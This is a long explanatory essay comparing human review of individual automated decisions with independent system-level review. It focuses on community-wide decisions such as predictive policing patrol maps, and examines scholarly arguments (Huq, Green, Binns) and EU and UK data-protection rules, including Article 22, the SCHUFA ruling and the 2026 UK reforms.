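# Human review and independent review of automated decisions that affect whole communities

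## What are human review and independent review, and which decisions affect whole communities?

Human review and independent review are two safeguards against bad decisions by software. In human review, a person considers a single decision that software has made or proposed, and can change it. In independent review, a body outside the organisation that uses the software examines the whole system and its overall results. Legislators and officials have put much of their trust in human review. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for some form of human review when governments use algorithms.

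Suppose a welfare office checks claims with software, and the software refuses a man housing support because his payslips do not match the income he declared. When he gets the refusal letter, he can point to the mistake, perhaps a late correction by his employer, and a caseworker can open his file and reverse the decision. Now suppose a police force uses software to forecast burglaries and, because of the forecast, sends extra patrols to one district every evening for a year. Residents may suffer fewer burglaries, or officers may keep stopping their sons on the way home, or both, but nobody gets a letter and there is no file for a caseworker to reopen. To find out whether the district was getting too many patrols, someone would have to compare it with other districts over months and look at what the patrols had found.

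### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is one that software makes or largely settles, whether or not a person signs it off. The software need not use artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. It separates both from decision support, where the software recommends and a person decides.

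The separation is much less clear in practice than on paper. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over whether a suspect went into custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS recounts that they frequently followed the tool. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Organisations that want to prove their staff still make the decisions usually point to overrides, the cases where someone departed from the tool's recommendation.

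The EDPS does not call such tools automated decision-making, but it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own. Defining a decision as automated when software largely settles it goes further, because a person's signature alone then makes no difference. This definition leaves some cases unclear. A force whose officers reject half of the recommendations is plainly using decision support, and one whose officers reject one in a thousand is plainly not, but many forces will fall in between. Someone also has to count how often officers reject recommendations, because no single suspect's file contains that number.

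### The two safeguards side by side

Human review comes in two forms. In one, a person considers the case before the decision takes effect. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to have a human make the final decision when it is likely to have a high or very high impact. Every such case gets a reviewer, even if the person affected doesn't know that software was involved.

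In the other form, the decision takes effect and a person reviews it only if someone asks. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey give people this right after a fully automated decision. He objects that it puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. The reviewer also sees an unrepresentative set of cases. If an office refuses 1,000 claims and 40 claimants ask for a review, the reviewer sees only the files of the 40 who were persistent enough to ask, and they may not be those whose files contain the worst errors.

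Independent review does not depend on any one claimant. It can happen before an organisation switches a system on, at intervals while the system runs, or after something goes wrong.

| | Human review before the decision | Human review on request | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Usually an employee of the deciding organisation, such as a caseworker or officer | Usually another employee of the same organisation | A body outside the deciding organisation |
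| When | Before the decision takes effect | After it takes effect, if someone asks | Before launch, during use, or after a failure |
| What the reviewer examines | One case, with the software's output beside it | One case, with the person's objection beside it | The system's data, rules and results across all cases |
| What the reviewer can change | That decision | That decision | Anything from nothing at all (a published finding) to the system's continued use |

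Supervision above the level of the single case can handle large numbers of cases, but it "sees individual harm late", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An audit published in November does little for a man who lost his housing support in March. The same work says this kind of supervision needs a record of actions, not just predictions. A police force would therefore log where the cars went and what the officers did there, as well as what the software had forecast.

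How much a reviewer can change depends on the reviewer's role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes software that transcribes what applicants say and then rates their suitability, but makes more transcription errors with some applicants than with others. A person who watches in real time can ignore the rating and judge the applicant afresh, but the software may still misjudge other applicants. The staff responsible for the whole system can warn their colleagues and switch the rating software off. Compliance staff can do both, and can also propose ways to fix the unfairness.

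### What independent review is not

An employer could fill all three of those posts with its own staff. These internal checks can be thorough and cover the whole system, but the checkers would answer to the managers who chose the software. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by United States agencies, calls internal audit units necessary but not sufficient. It proposes adding outside audits by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and inspectors general, along with a central review of the most important systems, modeled on the White House office that reviews major regulations.

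Inspectors general are hard to classify as independent or not, because they often belong to the agency they investigate but do not take orders from the people running the programme under investigation. Independence is a matter of degree, and the useful test is whether the officials who decided to use the system can choose the reviewer, narrow the questions or suppress the findings.

Courts are also independent, but they take up the dispute that the parties bring. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, in sentencing. The court allowed it as long as judges kept their discretion, and ordered that a list of known concerns accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green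 argues that the court relied on the judge's discretion when it should have looked harder at the quality of the tool. An independent reviewer would start with the tool's quality and would not need a defendant to bring a case.

Independent review also differs from a vote. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The department writes a report on the proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the plan. Unlike auditors, councillors have a mandate from voters to choose between competing interests. But they may be relying entirely on a report by the department that wants the technology, and an independent review could give them a second account to compare with it.

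Much of the later literature has borrowed Green's terms, which correspond roughly to human review and independent review. By "human oversight" he means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. That is human review before a decision, but he also discusses review on request under the same heading, so the term means roughly the same as human review. His "institutional oversight" is a looser match for independent review. It consists of a written justification by the agency, followed by approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Both concern the whole system, but an agency's own justification is an internal check and a council's approval is a vote, so an agency could satisfy Green's scheme without any outside body testing the software.

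Independent review is still done by people, who get tired, trust bad numbers and worry about their careers. If people are poor at catching software's mistakes, as Green argues from a large body of experiments, making them independent will not fix that. Independence changes their position, the information they can see and the power they hold. An outside position achieves little by itself, as the British exam regulator Ofqual showed in 2020. It used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm and, according to the EDPS, met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

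### Which decisions are group-level decisions

A group-level decision determines how benefits or burdens fall on a community without naming any individual. The community may be a place or a set of people who share some characteristic. Governments make such decisions routinely. For instance, local councils use data to map future demand for services. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2020), a British government advisory body, noted this practice in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, although it limited the review to significant decisions about individuals. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* mention a score that helps set a municipality's budget and so indirectly affects all its citizens.

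Many group-level decisions involve a group-level trade-off, a choice in which doing better for one community or aim means doing worse for another. Budgets and patrols involve such trade-offs because money or cars assigned to one district are not available to others.

Police software is a clear test of the definition because it comes in two types. Place-based prediction forecasts where crime is likely, and police use it to direct patrols. Person-based prediction scores how likely a named person is to offend or to be harmed. "Predictive policing" has no agreed definition, and the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of an American workshop, gives several speakers' definitions. But the distinction between places and persons is fairly stable, and it has legal weight. The EU's AI Act bans some person-based prediction but not area forecasts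 that involve no profiling of individuals, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. According to the campaign group Statewatch, in *New technology old injustice*, police across Europe increasingly use both types.

A patrol map fits the definition because it directs officers towards some streets and away from others without naming anyone. Vieth-Ditlmann's *Predictive Policing* describes systems in Berlin and other German cities whose forecasts mark entire neighbourhoods as more affected by crime. The decisions that follow concern individuals. If an officer on an extra patrol makes an empty stop, a police stop that finds no offence, the teenager who was stopped can complain about it but cannot easily complain about the map. A sergeant could override the map on a given night, which would be a kind of human review, but looking at one night would make it hard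 for her to spot a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions create the data that later justify the same decisions. For example, officers on extra patrols record extra offences, and those records then support sending the patrols back.

Each entry on a list of named people at risk is a judgement about one person, so a reviewer can open that person's file, and the person could dispute the entry if the police told him about it. Independent review is still useful, because nobody can see inconsistency in a single entry. In Los Angeles, the city's Office of Inspector General audited a person-based policing programme, Operation LASER, in response to the concerns of local activists. A speaker told the National Academies that the auditors found no strong evidence that the programme had reduced crime, and that they criticised its inconsistent enforcement, opacity and lack of accountability. The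 programme ended after the audit.

The loan model is the hardest of the three because it contains two decisions. Suppose a bank's software refuses 30 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 15 of every 100 from another. Each refusal is an individual decision about a named applicant, and a reviewer checking each file may find a low score and a defensible refusal every time. But somebody at the bank also chose which data the model would use and where to set the cut-off. That choice named no one, but it determined how credit would be distributed between the two groups, so it is a group-level decision. It is very likely a trade-off too, since definitions of fairness often conflict and no formula picks the right one. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* concluded that data scientists alone cannot make such choices, which are legitimate only "if society agrees and accepts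 them". An applicant who asks for human review will get someone who can approve her loan but, in most banks, cannot change the cut-off.

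## Why do people want a human involved in automated decisions?

A loan applicant may want a person to look at her file even if that person cannot change the approval cut-off. She may suspect that the software made a mistake, or she may feel that the bank should listen to her before it turns her down. More accurate software would help only with the first concern. Similarly, some arguments for human involvement are about accuracy, while others would apply even if the software were never wrong.

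Many people prefer human forecasters or deciders even where algorithms generally do better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) reviews research on the reasons. People like to feel in control, and some recoil morally or emotionally from a machine's judgement. Some believe that experts know things no algorithm could, or do not understand why algorithms do well. People also forgive a person's error more readily than an algorithm's. This preference can lead to worse results. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts how, in 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up software that was very good at finding defective water pipes, under pressure from the community. People went back to choosing where to look, and they found bad pipes at a far lower rate.

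Other people prefer automated decisions. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese gives the example of eBay, which offers buyers and sellers a fully automated tool for settling disputes. Customers who use the tool are apparently more inclined to return to eBay than customers who never have a dispute. Coglianese thinks that calls for human decisions may eventually fade, and that people may one day claim a right to machine decisions instead. Because preferences can change in this way, they do not show that a government owes anyone a human decision, and the case for one has to rest on reasons other than preference.

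### Mistakes and unusual cases

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. Then one person took the trouble to look into the result and found that the check had flagged her in error.

Stories like Taylor's persuade people that every automated decision needs a human reviewer. That conclusion follows only if software makes mistakes, reviewers can find out what it missed, and reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse.

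Software will misjudge some people. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, explain that developers usually tune a model to do well on average and judge it by averages such as accuracy. Some people fall outside the pattern through no fault of their own. The training data may include too few people like them, or may come from somewhere else, as when a model built on American criminal cases is used in Britain. The model may be too simple to capture the pattern, or nobody may have recorded a fact that matters. For example, a computer science department that admits graduate students on their degree subject and grades alone may turn away a good applicant who studied something else and then worked in the field.

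People make mistakes too, but different people make different ones. A candidate whom one manager overlooks may appeal to another, but if every employer uses the same hiring software, it may pass her over every time.

Cen and Raghavan propose that people have a right to be an exception. A decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person, even if the rule is highly accurate. She should consider how far the rule accounts for that person, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the harm could be severe, she should presume that the person is an exception and go ahead only when confident otherwise. Cen and Raghavan cite as a precedent *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let states impose the death penalty by fixed rule, without considering the offender's character and circumstances.

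The person does not have to prove that the software was wrong about him. The right also does not always require human review, because Cen and Raghavan ask for care in proportion to the risk, and a cursory check is enough when the risk is low. Software that flags its own doubtful cases could probably provide some of that care.

The argument that humans should be involved to catch mistakes gets weaker as software improves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect this, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* they look for a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines were better than any expert.

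### Individual justice, reasons and a hearing

One defence of human involvement is that officials owe each person individual justice. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines this as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Software that learns from data works by generalising. It rates a tenant by what happened to other tenants with similar records, and making it more accurate does not change that. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice.

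He sees two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and two officials who weigh every case afresh may treat similar tenants differently. Organisations may also give individual attention to some people and not others. If a housing office passes only borderline scores to a caseworker, a tenant with a clear-cut score never gets that attention, even if her circumstances are unusual. A further difficulty is that officials also generalise. A caseworker who has handled five hundred rent arrears cases will probably judge the next one by them, especially with forty more waiting. The argument supports review by someone with the time and the will to look properly, and not every human reviewer has both.

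The idea is strongest in criminal justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that courts that rely on predictive algorithms replace careful evaluation of the person with insights about a population, which she considers incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that making the tools fairer would not be enough, because a prediction about what someone may do next is not evidence of what they deserve. Her argument relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only people who deserve it and no more than they deserve.

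A caseworker can give the tenant individual attention by reading her file carefully, yet still refuse her without telling her why or letting her answer. The argument for reasons and a hearing rests on the premise that a state must justify itself to anyone it uses its power against. A hearing is also useful because the tenant knows things about her case that the file leaves out. Many lawyers value a hearing for its own sake, as a mark of respect for an equal citizen. Researchers associated with Tom Tyler have found that people are more likely to obey the law after officials have listened to them, although, as Huq notes, others have since challenged that evidence.

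The argument also assumes that software cannot listen. In support of this, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what an organisation can count, and that this changes the nature of the decision. If the tenant fell behind with her rent while nursing her mother, the system can consider her reason only if it is recorded as a number. The assumption looks weaker now that language models can read a letter and write a relevant reply. It is harder to say whether such a reply means that the state has heard the tenant, and improving the model will not settle that question.

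### Role-reversibility, responsibility and contest

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own defence of human involvement on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to the effects of such decisions. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day stand trial before a jury that includes the neighbour. Software can never be in that position, and they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

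Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. If so, democracies need role-reversible judges only while their judges are human. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, answer this general worry by pointing to mercy. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

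Some people want a human to decide because a human could one day be in the affected person's place. This argument works better for juries than for most offices that use automated decisions, since putting a person in charge does not guarantee that the roles could be reversed. A welfare caseworker with a secure salary may never claim the benefit she refuses, and a judge is unlikely ever to be a defendant.

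People also want somebody to answer for the result. If a wrong decision leaves a family homeless, they will want to know who is responsible, and software can't feel shame or lose its job. This is a good reason to put a named person in charge, but a weaker reason to have that person review every case, because the director who bought the software and approved its settings can answer for it too. Adding a junior reviewer with three minutes per file might even weaken accountability, because the director could blame the reviewer.

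Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. This right would add to American proposals for regulating AI, which had focused largely on whole systems and on checks before launch. Being able to contest a decision gives people some power over it, which an explanation alone would not. Their challenges may also help others, because a dispute over one decision can uncover errors throughout a system (Lawfare, *Challenging the Machine*).

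A right to contest a decision depends on notice, since people cannot challenge a decision they have not heard of. It does not obviously require a human at every stage. The eBay tool lets people contest things without one, but whether that would be acceptable for a housing claim depends on the other arguments, about hearings, equality and responsibility.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

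Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that any of this supports a general right to a human decision. People already choose a model's training data, target and settings, so he argues that a right to human involvement at some point would add almost nothing. The right would matter only if it required a person to step in after the software has classified the individual. He examines four possible justifications for requiring a person at that stage.

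One reason people want a human involved is accuracy across the whole population. But for tasks that both people and software can do, Huq thinks the evidence shows that software will often make fewer mistakes overall. He takes seriously the danger that its mistakes will fall more heavily on one race or sex, but he doesn't think returning to human deciders would fix this, because people make more mistakes and those can fall just as unequally.

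Huq's second candidate is the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons. He observes that most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, so the law seems to protect their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He also questions the link between human deciders and dignity. A welfare claimant might find a machine less humiliating than a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes, perhaps out of dislike. Huq thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right because officials grant it at their discretion.

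Catherine Taylor's case makes the argument from reason-giving harder for Huq to answer. He responds by considering everyone who would appeal, including claimants he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who were correctly refused but try their luck. In an invented example, software has wrongly refused 20 of the 100 people who appeal. A good reviewer reverses 16 of those refusals but also wrongly approves 20 of the other 80 claims. Mistakes rise from 20 to 24, and money that needier families could have had goes to people who don't qualify. A sharper reviewer or a different mix of appellants could reverse the result, so the example shows that human review can add mistakes, not that it usually does. Huq believes it generally does, relying partly on studies of officials who overrode risk scores.

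Huq has two further objections to appeals. When the law specifies in advance which facts matter, as a speed limit does, a claimant's new reasons cannot change the result. If the software lacks a fact that matters, he would add it to everyone's data instead of correcting only the files of the few people who complain.

Some lawyers base the right to a human decision on the idea that the state should have reasons for what it does and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons, for example when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that people supplied the reasons for software's decisions when they designed it.

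Huq's treatment of individuals is more subtle and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because of the odds, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen was not blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on the facts. Huq accepts that this difference matters when a court decides whether someone did something, because punishment deters people only if it depends on what they actually do. He thinks it matters much less for predictions, which are what governments mostly use machine learning for.

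The remaining justification concerns wider effects: a person in the process might slow the state down, guard against automation bias, or counterbalance organisations that grow powerful by holding data. Huq shares some of these concerns, but thinks individuals deciding separately whether to press a claim are badly placed to address them. He prefers checks on the tool as a whole, such as frequent audits.

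### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq's alternative, which he offers tentatively, is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a forecast is calibrated when events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants a 20% chance of rearrest within two years. If police rearrest 200 of them, the score is calibrated. Suppose too that half of the defendants live in the north of the city and half in the south:

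| Defendants with a 20% score | Number | Rearrested | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| South | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Whole city | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The tool's scores are accurate on average for the city but wrong for each half of it. It scores northern defendants as twice as risky as they are. A judge with one northern defendant in front of her could not detect this, because the error appears only when somebody counts outcomes across many defendants. A right to a human decision would get that defendant a judge, but he would need a right to a well-calibrated decision to get the correct score of 10%.

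Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. He would require at least that a tool not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the usual standards of its industry, and he wants the law to incorporate due process, privacy and equality. He has good reason to ask for more than statistical calibration. Rearrests are actions by police, so a score can match them perfectly and still misjudge crime. A judge with a calibrated score must still decide how high a risk justifies detention. Calibration does not remove unequal errors either. Huq points out that equalising one common measure of false positives between groups will make another unequal.

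He also thinks governments should not use software when they lack enough historical data, or when they have nothing measurable that stands for what they care about. Critics have made that objection to software that rates teachers. He also considers software unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component.

### Replies to Huq

Coglianese finds Huq's analysis persuasive and says that everyone interested in AI in courts and agencies must contend with it. Solove and Matsumi more broadly challenge the kind of reasoning it relies on. They describe an "Awful Human Argument", that people decide so badly that machines will do better, and a "Better Together Argument", that machines will improve human decisions. They argue that both are far too optimistic about decisions that concern people, which involve special emotional and moral considerations.

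Their point about countable data is the most serious objection to Huq. A researcher can show that software makes fewer mistakes than officials only if there is an agreed outcome against which to count them. If officials used to decide whether a family needed help, and the software estimates whether its record resembles those of families approved before, the two are doing different jobs and their error rates do not settle which is better. Huq can reply that he already excludes software where no measurable outcome stands for the real question. The remaining disagreement is about how often that is the case, and welfare is a much harder example for Huq than predicting missed court dates, which a clerk can record.

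However, Solove and Matsumi, like Green, hold that people often review algorithmic output badly. If they are right about both points, a government should sometimes not use the software at all.

Binns's argument does not depend on error rates, so Huq's evidence about accuracy cannot refute it. Someone who believes that a court owes each defendant individual judgement may accept more mistakes as a result. Similarly, Huq is right that nobody can demand mercy, but a defendant may still reasonably object to a system in which mercy is impossible. Huq concedes that he may not have a complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their participation as responsible equals. He says only that he does not find Allan's idea compelling in general.

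Huq's most practical objection is that time spent on single cases is taken from testing the tool. Kaminski and Urban's position weakens this objection, because appeals are part of the testing if they reveal faults. Huq does allow that individual review may help to detect systemic problems. But in Catherine Taylor's case, he holds that the pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her. She could be entitled to better software and still have nowhere to live while it was being built.

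### When the decision is a patrol map

Huq analyzes only state action that gives benefits to individuals or coerces them, so his analysis doesn't cover maps that direct police patrols. Most arguments for human involvement also apply only to decisions about a particular person.

A human reviewer can still catch some mistakes when an automated decision affects a whole community. A police sergeant can override a crime forecast map if she knows that the man behind last month's burglaries is now in custody, or that the software has logged every assault victim at the hospital's address. But no individual's facts can prove the map wrong in the way that Catherine Taylor's proved her result wrong, and one quiet day does not disprove a forecast of more burglaries in a district.

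The right to be an exception, which Cen and Raghavan describe for individuals, could also be extended to communities. A district may be an exception to a rule that fits the rest of the city, for instance because its residents report minor thefts that people elsewhere ignore. Cen and Raghavan's three considerations would make sense there too: how well the model fits the district, how uncertain its forecast is, and how much harm extra patrols might do. However, somebody would have to invoke the right on the district's behalf.

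Individual justice applies only to the police stops that result from the map. An officer who stops a teenager should judge him by what he was doing, but "this is a high-crime street" is a generalisation from what other people have done there. Even if every officer judged people by their own actions, the district might still be getting too many patrols.

American law already has different rules on reasons and hearings for decisions about individuals and decisions about whole communities. Huq notes that people have no right to take part individually in making legislation or general regulations, however much these affect them. He cites two Denver cases. In 1908 the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged for paving their street, but in 1915 it required none when the state raised property valuations across the whole city. A patrol map is more like the citywide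 valuations. Police could still give the public their reasons and hold a meeting in the district, which would respect the premise that the state must justify itself, but no resident would get a hearing on her own case.

Role-reversibility, the idea that people who make a decision should also be subject to its effects, is still a reason to involve humans, but it does not favour the usual decision-maker. Police can't stop software on the street, but they probably won't stop a commander who lives in a quiet suburb either. Residents of the patrolled district would have to share in the decision, and perhaps so would residents of the district that loses the patrols, who face more burglaries.

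People want someone to answer for the result of an automated decision, and that applies fully to a predictive policing map. Whoever chose the software and decided what it should predict should answer for the map, since the sergeant on duty did neither.

Kaminski and Urban's right to contest doesn't work here because the map produces no decision addressed to anyone, so nobody receives notice of a decision to contest. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* offers a way around this by proposing several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Affected groups would then hold rights, not just be consulted. But someone has to exercise a group right, and people in the same district may disagree about how to use it, since some are shopkeepers who want more patrols and others are parents whose sons the officers keep stopping.

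Huq argues against human review, but he also thinks software is not fit to decide ethical questions, and that limit matters more here. He could leave a prediction, such as a burglary forecast, to a machine if the crime data were good enough. But deciding how many extra stops one district should put up with so that another has fewer burglaries is an ethical question.

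## Does the legal right to human review cover decisions about areas?

The legal right to human review almost certainly does not cover decisions about areas, in either the European Union or Britain. The right comes from data protection law, which protects the individual whose personal data an organisation uses (the "data subject"). A person gains the right when software makes a serious decision about them. Residents of a heavily patrolled district usually cannot identify any such decision, even if software drew the patrol map and nobody checked it. Equality law is more useful to British residents because it requires the police to consider how their policies affect whole groups.

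### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Legislators had individuals in mind from the start. A French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, back to this rule. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and either has a legal effect on a person or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

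An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that, to take a decision outside the article, human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in the lead*, a report for London's councils by the law firm Shoosmiths (2026), describes an Austrian case about whether human involvement was enough. The court gave weight to the fact that the organisation trained its advisers to assess cases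 independently, routinely checked the software's results, kept records, and had its advisers discuss the outcome with the people concerned. If an organisation does all this, its decisions probably fall outside Article 22, so the people it assesses cannot use the article to demand another review.

Since a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, organisations can no longer avoid Article 22 simply by having one firm calculate a score and another issue the decision. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency withheld the details and replied that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo summarises the ruling. Otherwise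 she could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation of a decision it had not made.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs police work on crime, and its Article 11 contains a similar rule. Fair Trials' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, which predates the EU's AI Act, criticises both articles for not covering decisions that software largely makes but a person signs off. The campaign group also objects that member states can authorise fully automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards, which it says the EU has not properly defined. The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed the gap over largely automated decisions. Neither objection concerns areas, and the paper deals mainly with risk assessments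 of individuals.

### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR. The Act also added sections 50A to 50D, which bind the police when they deal with crime, to the Data Protection Act 2018. Both sets of rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

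| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on the person | Solely automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, GDPR | Most organisations in the EU | Legal or similarly significant | Forbidden unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows them |
| Article 11, Law Enforcement Directive | EU police and other criminal justice authorities, through national law | Adverse legal effect, or a significant effect | Forbidden unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards |
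| Articles 22A–22D, UK GDPR | Most organisations in the UK | Legal or similarly significant | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted for special category data such as health or ethnicity |
| Sections 50A–50D, Data Protection Act 2018 | UK police and other law enforcement bodies | Adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data |

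Until February, the 2018 Act's part on *Law enforcement processing* barred the police from taking a significant decision by software alone unless a law required or authorised it. Now they need such a law, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision uses sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

A force can withhold all four safeguards if it needs to, for example to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore get a human review without knowing about it. The review could correct a mistake in his file, but he would have no chance to put his case.

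What counts as meaningful involvement matters twice in these rules, since it determines whether a decision is automated at all and whether a secret reconsideration is good enough. The fullest explanation is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March that uses "ADM" for automated decision-making. According to the draft, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome;
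- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because designers finish their work long before the software assesses anyone. Huq, by contrast, counts the designers' choices as human involvement.

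The draft would cover organisations that call their software "decision support" but give staff no real say. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment. Many described their tools as decision support, but according to Inside Privacy the regulator found there was often no meaningful human involvement.

The ICO had not published the final guidance by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, predicted final guidance in the summer. The ICO's *Technology* page later gave the date as "Winter 2026", and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but the Mondaq commentary predicts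 that it will not take effect until 2027.

Police forces have even less guidance. The ICO's overview of the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), limits it to the UK GDPR and refers the police to a separate guide. That guide, *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, still explained the old rule when the ICO put it under review. It described solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. The ICO intends to cover the police rules too. Its preferred option in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, is a single update for both regimes.

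### A patrol map under each test

Suppose that software divides a city into squares and picks twenty for the police to patrol each evening. This decision selects squares rather than people, so it does not meet section 50C's requirement that the force take the decision "in relation to a data subject". The ICO reads the parallel rules in the UK GDPR the same way, explaining in *What is ADM?* (2026) that they "relate to the decisions you take about individual people". The decision may well meet a separate requirement of section 50C, that it be based at least partly on personal data, since the forecast may use burglary records, which contain victims' names and addresses.

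Very small squares are an exception. If the only home in a square is a farmhouse where one man lives alone, marking the square for nightly visits comes close to a decision about him. He could argue that the map identifies him, which a resident of a square with 300 flats could not do.

Whether the map counts as a solely automated decision depends on how the force uses it. If the software sends the squares straight to the screens in patrol cars, no human is involved. If a sergeant receives the list before the shift, understands its weaknesses and can change it, the decision is hers, at least if she considers every square. Signing the list unread would not be enough. The SCHUFA ruling, which British courts may consider but need not follow, could help residents, because the forecast might count as the decision if the sergeant draws strongly on it. But SCHUFA's score was about the woman who wanted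 the loan, and a forecast of burglaries in a square is not about any of its residents.

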